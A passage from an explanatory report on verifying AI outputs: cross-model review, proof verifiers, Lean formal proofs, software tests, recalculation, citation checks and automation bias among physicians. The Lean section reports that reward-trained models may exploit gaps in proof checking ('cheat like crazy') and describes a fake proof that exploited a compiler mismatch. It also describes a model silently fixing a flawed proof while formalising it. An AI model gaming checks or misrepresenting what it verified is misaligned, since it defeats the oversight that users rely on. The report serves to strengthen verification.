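The study also has practical weaknesses. Song is the only author, and the Claude results come from Song's earlier studies, which kept no raw output. A program decided whether each reported problem matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It also counted real but unplanted errors as false alarms. The three runs of fresh Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the run that found 56. But the result does not depend on that choice alone, because across the runs even the worst mixed pair found more of the errors (44.7%) than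 the best pair of Claude reviews (42.7%).

The best reviewer may depend on the kind of work. For tutorials, each of the six setups that used a different model scored higher than any of the four that used Claude, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. For code, Claude in a fresh session did best. Song did not test whether chance could explain these differences, but they are a reason for a software team and a legal department to run their own comparisons.

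A different model also makes its own mistakes. About 9% of the other models' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge. Most of these flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent, similar to Qwen3 32B's false claim that Minecraft has no copper horse armor. A user who accepts every correction from the second model would introduce some new errors.

Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another. If both models would give the same wrong answer, the grader marks it as right. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The graders underrated more accurate models because they marked some right answers wrong. Human checks of the grades therefore need a separate sample for each model being graded.

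### Verifiers with a narrower job

A verifier is a model asked only to judge whether a given answer is right. This should be easier than producing the answer, since a model can notice a faulty step in a proof without having to find a proof itself. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues had six models judge AI-written proofs of Olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already graded the proofs.

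The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Guessing would score 50%. The averages ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Sometimes the verifier repeated a flawed step and approved it. In other cases, it identified a missing argument, supplied it and then passed the proof. Both checks were less independent because the verifier followed the proof's reasoning instead of testing it.

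More specific instructions helped. One prompt asked the verifier to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed any repair, which used the model's habit of filling gaps to find them. An automated search produced 12 prompts with different instructions. GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of the 12, and in 108 with the strictest single prompt. The figure of 137 is probably too high, because the search had refined the prompts on the same 140 proofs. A user can therefore make two checks less alike by giving one model different tasks, as well as by using two models.

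These prompts also caused many false alarms. With the worst one, 37.3% of correct proofs were rejected. How much this matters depends on how rare errors are. Suppose two verifiers each check the same 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges 88% of right and wrong answers correctly | 44 of 50 | 114 of 950 | 28% |
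| Catches 96% of errors but rejects 37% of right answers | 48 of 50 | 352 of 950 | 12% |

The stricter verifier catches four more errors but also rejects 238 more correct answers. Someone has to review each rejection, and a reviewer who finds that seven out of eight are wrong may start to ignore them.

To reduce false alarms, Naik and colleagues combined 12 verdicts from eight prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight were favorable. This raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points, and the improvement carried over to models and sets of proofs not used in the search. On one set, Qwen3.5-35B rose from 75.5% to 85.2%. Frontier models have since become much better at mathematics, but any verifier that reads ordinary written proofs still has to trade missed errors against false alarms. A formal proof checker avoids this trade-off for proofs written in its language.

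### Judging work that has no answer key

Research plans are harder to judge than proofs, because a flawed proof contains a step that a verifier can point to, while nobody knows which plan will work until someone tries it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. The test has 92 pairs, all ones where the researcher was strongly confident and rated the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

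Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researcher's choice 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were close to guessing, although both were among the strongest models on other kinds of work. Other human researchers would match the choice an estimated 77% of the time, well above even the best model. Each model's score has a margin of about 10 points either way, so the models' ranking is uncertain.

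Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals caused changes of up to 25 points in a model's stated probability that one was better. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A panel of models that share this bias could agree on the weaker proposal.

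Human preferences are an imperfect standard too. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used little text and had no web search. Fable 5 did improve with more effort, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, but the other four models tested at different settings did not improve consistently.

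A second model's approval is weak evidence for someone choosing between two business strategies or research plans. Even if its errors are fairly independent of the first model's, it may make too many for its verdict to be much use.

### When a second model is still worth its cost

Two models can share many errors and still be more useful together than either alone. On the everyday calculations that Herambourg and colleagues tested, the correlation between models' results was between 0.40 and 0.65, and the models often made different kinds of mistakes. If reviewers in the worked example had correlations in that range, a second reviewer would reduce the 100 remaining errors to between 52 and 72. This estimate is rough, because models that fail on the same calculations may not overlook the same errors when reviewing.

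Wrong answers are also easy to notice when they differ. On the question about the $50,000 deposit, three of the five models gave different wrong balances, so comparing any two of them would have shown that at least one was wrong. The other two models both gave the right balance. Two models are less likely to give the same wrong figure than to pick the same wrong option out of four, so agreement on an exact figure is stronger evidence that the answer is right. It is still weak evidence if both models may have misread the question in the same way.

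A weaker reviewer can still catch errors that a stronger one misses. In a small test by Song on 12 news articles, with three reviews by each model, GPT-5.4 found 77% of the errors, Claude found 56%, and together they found 86%. Part of that gain comes from counting six reviews instead of three, but Claude found some errors that GPT-5.4 had missed in all three attempts.

Whether a second review is worth paying for depends on its cost and the harm an error does. Suppose each review in the worked example costs $0.50, including the time spent on false alarms, so that reviewing all 10,000 outputs costs $5,000. If every reviewer misses the same 15% of errors, the second review removes about 24 errors, at roughly $210 each. That would be worth paying to catch a wrong medication dose, but not a bad restaurant recommendation. A third review of the same kind would remove only one or two more errors,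 at about $3,600 each, because nearly all the remaining errors are ones that every such reviewer misses.

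## Checks that rest on proofs, tests, recalculation and sources

If two models both give the answer that 8,051 is not a prime number, both could still be wrong. But if one also gives the factorization 8,051 = 83 × 97, a single multiplication settles the question, whereas finding those factors by trying one prime after another takes 23 attempts. The factors are a certificate, meaning extra information that makes an answer easier to check than it was to find. Multiplying them on a calculator is an independent check, because a calculator is no more likely to miss an error when a model made it.

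Computer scientists still don't know whether problems whose solutions are easy to check are also easy to solve. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* describes this as the P versus NP problem.

A certificate may support only part of a claim. Suppose a model has to staff ten night shifts with as few nurses as possible, no nurse may work more than two shifts, and the model proposes a roster with five nurses. Anyone can read the roster and confirm that it follows the rule. But the roster doesn't show that five is the minimum, which needs the separate argument that four nurses could cover only eight shifts.

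Different kinds of answers call for different certificates.

| Answer | What to ask for | What the check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem | A formal proof | The formal statement follows from the listed assumptions | Whether the statement says what its author meant |
| A program | Tests | The program works on the tested inputs | All other inputs |
| A figure | The source data and the method | The figure follows from the data | Whether the data are right and complete |
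| A cited fact | The passage in the source | The source supports the claim | Whether the source is right |
| A pattern in data | A test on data that played no part in finding it | The pattern holds beyond the original data | Flaws that both sets of data share |

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers skips obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include every one. For example, the claim that the first *n* odd numbers sum to *n*² can be proved in steps. It holds for *n* = 1. If it holds for some *n*, adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)², so it also holds for *n* + 1. If a model wrote 2*n* − 1 by mistake, the sum would no longer equal (*n* + 1)², and Lean would reject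 the step.

Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, decides whether a proof is valid by applying fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is not a complete safeguard, because Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs showed that separately written programs can share faults.

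The software around the kernel can also mislead a user. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean's editor marked as a valid proof. The company had found a mismatch in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, while the faster compiled code gave the whole text. The fake proof used both results to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows. The kernel worked correctly, but the proof had added an axiom, which is an assumption accepted without proof, that the compiled code could be trusted. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

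Listing the proof's axioms in Lean would have revealed the extra one. This check matters because a single false axiom is enough to prove that 2 = 5, as Lean's manual demonstrates. The manual also describes four levels of checking.

| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted this theorem's proof | An earlier result that the proof uses may be incomplete, or may rest on a false axiom |
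| List the axioms | Reveals gaps and extra assumptions anywhere in the proof | Code may have slipped an unchecked theorem past the kernel |
| Run the stored proof through the kernel again | Catches such code | A determined attacker may have changed how Lean interprets the statement |
| Build the proof in isolation and compare its statement with one from a trusted person | Catches that attack | The trusted statement may be wrong, or Lean itself may have a fault |

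Lean's guidance puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. This caution makes sense because training that rewards a model for getting proofs accepted can teach it to exploit any gap in the checking. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that AI models given a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal can exceed the account balance. Someone writes the formal statement as "balance minus withdrawal is at least 0", using natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and the statement is true even when a customer with $3 withdraws $5. Lean will accept a very short proof of it, but the bank will have learned nothing about its software. The statement should have been "the withdrawal is no larger than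 the balance".

Some mistakes in a statement get noticed because they make it impossible to prove. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Without the word "positive", the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and no valid proof could exist. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove, as in the bank example, are more dangerous because Lean gives no sign that anything is wrong.

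A person can check a theorem's short statement even when the proof is too long to read. Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem runs to 13 million lines, but according to Anthropic, people wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the goal. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already reviewed a definition in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that the proof's reviewers first confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

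When a theorem is about the physical world, someone also has to judge its assumptions. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) uses Lean to show that certain theories of particle physics cannot have certain symmetries. Lean makes the assumptions explicit, but physicists have to decide whether they hold in nature.

### What people had to check in November 2026

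For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13 × 13 table, each is a sum of more than six billion products. Mathematicians know fast ways to calculate the determinant, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no procedure using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. This conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of it on November 23.

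Three separately built checkers accepted Anthropic's proof. According to the company's notes, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, no human mathematician had checked it, and Lean confirms only the statements in the formal files. The checkers had verified the logic, but people still had to confirm the definitions. If the definition of a procedure had accidentally forbidden using an intermediate result twice, all three checkers would still have accepted the proof. It would have established a weaker theorem, though, because many shortcuts depend on reusing results. A second formal statement, written by someone else, would guard against that mistake better than a fourth checker.

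The definitions were harder to judge in OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI had a written proof on September 9 but waited for the Lean version, which it finished on October 16, according to the announcement that Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). Five physicists then checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted the result on November 10, although they said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Lean had checked the reasoning, so the physicists mainly needed to confirm that the Lean proof addressed the right problem.

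The committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), also criticized the lack of proper credit for the earlier human work behind the proof. According to Mint, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Lean can confirm that a step is valid but cannot identify who thought of it. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* explains that OpenAI had left crediting earlier researchers to its expert groups.

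In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit disputes that the theorem is the one required by the Millennium Prize problem. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes proofs that rely only on compactness, a method that can show that a limit exists without establishing its properties. Other techniques must establish those properties, and Woit argues that OpenAI's proof doesn't do enough of this. The committee judged that the proof does settle the existence half of the problem. Jaffe is a member, which lends weight to the committee's reading of the description. Both sides can accept that the Lean proof is valid, because they disagree about what a sentence in the English description means.

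### When the written proof is a different one

A formal proof may also fail to support the article published with it. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, both as an article and in Lean (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two versions differ. In one lemma, the article limits the size of a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version proves less because it needs *m* + 5.

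*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A researcher can therefore rely on the main theorem, but the Lean proof does not justify borrowing a lemma from the article. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives another reason for care, reporting that an AI reviewer found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, though the main conclusions survived.

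A model can even repair an argument while translating it into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, the expression equals 1 but that product equals −1. The model used the right factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and produced a Lean proof that passed. A student who took that result as confirmation of the original proof would have kept the mistake.

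### Tests and proofs for software

Tests can reveal bugs but cannot prove that none remain. The faulty arithmetic-progression program from Bottman and Oblomkov uses *n* − 2 in place of *n* − 1, yet it would pass every test that used only constant sequences, because their terms differ by 0.

Trying every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and running a billion tests per second would take more than 10²² years. Random tests can still put an upper bound on how often a program fails. If 3,000 random inputs all give the right result, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But that bound applies only to inputs chosen in the same way, so it is weak evidence about rare inputs that an attacker looks for.

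A formal proof can cover every input of a certain kind. In a project with the company Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with the seL4 operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years to verify.

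One of the guarantees covers single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips. These programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover longer inputs or programs that run several threads at once, and it does not rule out wrong results, since a program can miscalculate without making a memory error. Before relying on the guarantee, a company would need to compare the size limit with the longest input its product accepts, and confirm that the product uses the library as the test programs do.

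The proof also has to describe the program that actually runs. In Lean, the text-cutting function's definition behaved differently from its compiled code, so a valid proof about the definition could still have given false assurance about the running program.

### Recalculating a figure

Suppose a hospital gives a model these records and asks what share of its patients returned within a month.

| Ward | Patients | Returned | Rate |
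|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| B | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| C | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The model writes a program that averages the three rates and reports 15%. The right answer is 7%, because 70 of the 1,000 patients returned. Running the program again will give the same result, so the hospital needs separate code, written from the original question and records by someone who has not seen the model's program. A programmer who has seen it may copy the mistake of averaging the rates.

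Comparing totals would also catch the error and takes less time. A 15% return rate among 1,000 patients would mean 150 returned, but the wards recorded only 70. An extreme case shows the method's flaw. If ward C had only one patient, who returned, the model's program would output 38%, although only 56 of 951 patients had returned.

Errors in units need their own check. Suppose a vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner tells a model that the dog weighs 44 pounds. If the model multiplies 5 by 44, it will recommend 220 mg, and repeating the multiplication on a calculator will give the same answer. Writing out the units exposes the error, because milligrams per kilogram times pounds does not give milligrams. The dog weighs about 20 kilograms, so the prescribed dose is 100 mg.

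Recalculation can't correct faulty records. If ward B had failed to record some of its returning patients, two correctly written programs would both produce a rate that is too low. Counting the files and rows that each program read would catch a different problem, such as the two unopened sales files that an agent left out of its report. The best way to check a patient count or a bank balance is to compare it with a second record that someone else keeps.

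### Opening the source

A citation needs two checks, first that the source exists and then that it supports the claim. Suppose a model writes, "OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is wrong (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026)." The article exists and the names and year are right, so the citation passes the first check. It also appears to pass the second, because the title, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, seems to fit and, according to the summary at the top, the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

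Bastounis and colleagues say that they make no claims about whether the written proof is correct, and that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. The model's summary misreports a difference between the two versions as an error in the proof, and a lawyer or journalist who read only the summary could repeat the mistake. In the HalluHard results with web search, unsupported claims were several times as common as invented sources, so checking whether a source supports a claim will usually find more errors than checking whether the source exists.

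The check is quicker if the model has to quote the exact passage it relied on. A text search can confirm that the passage exists, and the reader can then check the surrounding paragraphs for conditions and exceptions. The quotation alone isn't enough, because a model could quote the summary of the Navier–Stokes article accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion.

A citation that passes both checks shows only what the source says. A court may since have overturned the decision, or a journal may have retracted the study. For an important claim, the reader should also search for later sources and for ones that disagree. Two articles that rely on the same study count as one piece of evidence.

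### Testing a pattern on new data

Suppose a model searches patient records for blood markers that predict a disease. It tests 200 markers, none of which is actually connected to the disease. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about ten will look like predictors by chance. Recalculating the results will confirm them all, because the patterns really are in those records.

Researchers can use held-out data to separate chance patterns from real ones. They set some patients aside before the search and test the ten markers on them afterwards. On average, only 0.5 chance patterns will pass. But researchers can use the held-out patients only once. If the model uses the results to adjust its list and tries again, it will start to find patterns peculiar to those patients too.

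A language model tested on last year's elections may have been trained on the results, so a fair test of its predictions must use events that happened after its training data ended.

Replication, in which other researchers collect new data, can also expose flaws in the original measurements. If a hospital's machine gives readings that are too high for older patients, the error will affect the held-out records as much as the rest of the data. Researchers who collect new data at a hospital with a different machine are more likely to notice the error.

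Even a failed prediction may not show that a scientific theory is wrong. In introducing the interview *Terence Tao*, Patel points out that Copernicus's model, with its circular orbits around the sun, was less accurate than Ptolemy's older Earth-centered model. Confirming the correct idea, that the planets orbit the sun, took far longer than any company could wait for the answer to a research question.

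### Answers without a certificate

Some of the most important questions people ask models have no certificate. Suppose a model attributes a patient's tiredness to an underactive thyroid. A blood test can confirm that the thyroid is underactive, but not that it is causing the tiredness, which may also come from poor sleep or depression. Even if the patient improves after treatment, they might have improved without it. Some diagnoses have a near-certificate, such as a biopsy that shows cancer, but getting one can take time and carry risks.

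A legal strategy has a similar problem. A lawyer can look up the deadlines, read the cited cases and recalculate the possible damages, but none of that shows whether settling is better than going to trial.

A forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome, but one outcome proves little. If a model gives a 70% chance that a supplier will go bankrupt and the supplier survives, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Comparing a hundred such forecasts with their outcomes would show how well calibrated the model is, but not whether the next supplier will fail.

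## Human review and how much checking a decision deserves

When no certificate can settle a question, such as whether a client should go to trial, the check depends on an expert's judgment. Experts can check the model's answer independently by answering the question themselves before they see it. If they read the model's answer first, their judgment may not be independent, because the answer can change what they think. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it.

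### When doctors follow a wrong suggestion

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

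In 48 cases, a physician was initially right and the model was wrong. The physicians abandoned the right answer in 17 of these cases, mostly when a source seemed to support the model.

| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

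It made sense for the physicians to look for support in the sources, since the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. But this left them most vulnerable when a wrong answer came with a convincing source. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and wrong answers may seem well supported mainly on hard questions. Difficulty alone can't explain the changes, though, because these physicians had already answered correctly on their own.

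Training in using AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3%, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult the recommendations.

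If the whole gap came from the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. But the other group had correct advice on them, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Separating the two effects would take a third group working without AI.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

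Explanations don't reliably help either. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not prevent this.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary medical practice that compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. A classifier could barely tell them apart, which suggests that physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. The result is weaker evidence about rare errors, since a physician who accepted one wrong suggestion in fifty would write much the same notes as everyone else.

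### Time pressure, effort and rare errors

People are especially likely to skip verification when they have a lot on their minds, according to a review by Parasuraman and Manzey summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined the effect of time pressure on medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples. The researchers recorded whether each estimate fell above or below a 25% threshold. In 38 of 560 estimates made with AI advice, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to change a correct judgment to a wrong one. This happened about as often with time pressure as without it, but the estimates seemed to be further off when time was short. The researchers had to discard some data and ran no significance test on this result.

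The 7% is also a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so it looks lower than it would if it covered only cases where advice could do harm. The 17 of 48 in the dermatology study counts only cases where a right answer was followed by wrong advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when corrections took extra work, and people with a more favorable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Reviewers will therefore leave more errors uncorrected if the review screen lets them accept an answer with one click but requires a typed explanation to correct it.

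Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

This can happen even to an attentive reviewer. Suppose a reviewer gives each output a suspicion score, and wrong outputs score two standard deviations higher on average than right ones. If half of the outputs are wrong, the reviewer makes the fewest wrong calls by flagging everything above the midpoint between the two averages, which catches 84% of the errors. If only 2% are wrong, most outputs with fairly high scores are right, so the best cutoff is much higher and catches only 17% of the errors. A reviewer who treats a missed error as 49 times as bad as a false alarm should go back to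 the midpoint, which again catches 84% of the errors but also flags 16% of the right outputs.

Reviewers can therefore get worse at catching errors as the model improves. In the physician and radiologist experiments, 30% to 50% of the later cases contained planted or staged errors, so the results may overstate how well people catch the errors of a model that is wrong 2% of the time.

### Judging before or after seeing the answer

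One remedy is to have the expert decide before seeing the model's suggestion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in a randomized trial with 70 US physicians and a customized GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other wrote an assessment first, then received the AI's opinion and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with theirs.

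| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | – |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

This is good evidence about average performance but weak evidence about checking. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), so a physician who deferred to it would usually have gained. To catch the model's errors, a reviewer needs to know what happens in the minority of cases where it is wrong, and an average over all cases may not show that.

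Judging first is not enough, since the dermatology physicians all answered before seeing the model's answer and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers. But writing down the first judgment leaves a record of each disagreement, which a third person can then settle. If the physician sees the AI's answer first, nobody can find out what the physician would have thought without it.

The model's answer can also lose its independence if the prompt includes the user's conclusion. Physicians in the second group pasted their own assessment into the AI together with the case. The AI was instructed to analyze the case before considering the physician's view, but Everett and colleagues saw signs that it did not. Anyone who wants a second opinion from a model should give it the facts of the case without their own conclusion.

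A warning can direct reviewers' attention to the right cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an average rating from three models of different families with a traffic-light color. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. The light may still be green when the other models would have made the same error.

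### A trial of the whole arrangement

The effect of automation bias depends on how often the machine is wrong and what the reviewer would have done without it. The most direct way to test whether a person and a machine work well together is to compare their combined results with those of the old process.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women, matched the amount of human review to the risk. An AI program that reads images, not a language model, rated each mammogram's risk. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read the riskiest ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without AI. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, found that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised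 no more false alarms. In earlier results from the trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, the news service ecancer reported.

The gain in detection probably overstates the benefit to patients. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. For each interval cancer, screening found about 2.8 cancers without AI (a detection rate of 73.8%) and about 4.1 with AI (80.5%). Given 12% fewer interval cancers, this means screening found about 29% more cancers in the AI group. Some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm, or radiologists might have found them in time at the next screening.

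Dratsch and colleagues' finding that radiologists tend to follow wrong suggestions is compatible with the Swedish trial, in which the arrangement as a whole worked at least as well as two radiologists, with real software and real patients. A law firm or hospital can't conclude from the trial that its own use of a language model is safe, but it can copy the method on a smaller scale. It could assign incoming files at random to the old procedure or the new one and have experts grade the results without knowing which procedure was used.

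### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost when:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the review

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs $50,000. Reviewing an output then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.7 × $50,000 = $700, so a $200 review is worth it. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the review prevents an average loss of only $70 and is no longer worth $200.

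| Error rate | Share caught | Loss prevented per output | Cost of review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | $700 | $200 | $500 |
| 2% | 20% | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| 0.2% | 70% | $70 | $200 | −$130 |
| 0.2% | 50% | $50 | $20 | $30 |

With a 70% catch rate, the review breaks even at an error rate of about 0.57%. At a 2% error rate, it breaks even when the reviewer catches only one error in five, so even a mediocre reviewer can be worth paying. The last row shows that a cheaper check, such as looking up whether a cited case exists, can still be worthwhile when a full review no longer is.

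The rule leaves out the harm a reviewer can do. If the reviewer in the first row also makes 1% of the right outputs wrong, and each of these errors costs the same $50,000, the average cost is $490 per output and the net gain falls from $500 to $10. At an error rate of 0.2%, the same reviewer would do far more harm than good. Reviewers should have to give a reason for each change, and a second person should check changes to important outputs.

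The error rate has to come from the user's own kind of work, not from a benchmark. If a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the user can apply the rule separately to high-confidence and low-confidence answers and check the low-confidence ones more thoroughly.

Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible losses. A company can absorb an occasional $50,000 error, but a patient can't recover from a fatal dose. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time can still have a good average. Aviation uses a limit instead, and the US regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A hospital should likewise decide how much risk of irreversible harm it will accept, then add checks until the risk is below that limit.

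### Auditing a sample

Applying the rule requires an estimate of the error rate, which people usually get by carefully checking a random sample of outputs. It is easy to read too much into a sample with no errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an audit that finds none is still consistent with a true error rate of about 1%. More generally, when a sample contains no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3 divided by the sample size.

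In the example above, a company could stop the $200 reviews once it knew the error rate was below 0.57%. To establish that, it would need to review about 525 outputs without finding an error, which would cost $105,000. If it produces 10,000 outputs a year, reviewing them all would cost $2 million. To establish a rate below 0.2%, it would need about 1,500 outputs without an error.

These figures assume that the auditor catches every error. An auditor who catches only 70% could find nothing in 300 outputs while the true rate was as high as 1.4%. The company can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% range from about 57% to 83%. Planting errors should also keep reviewers more alert by making errors less rare, but real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

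Audits also go out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability is valid only for the exact system that produced it, so the affected parts need retesting when the model, prompt or tools change. For example, a law firm whose supplier switches models in March can't rely on its January audit.

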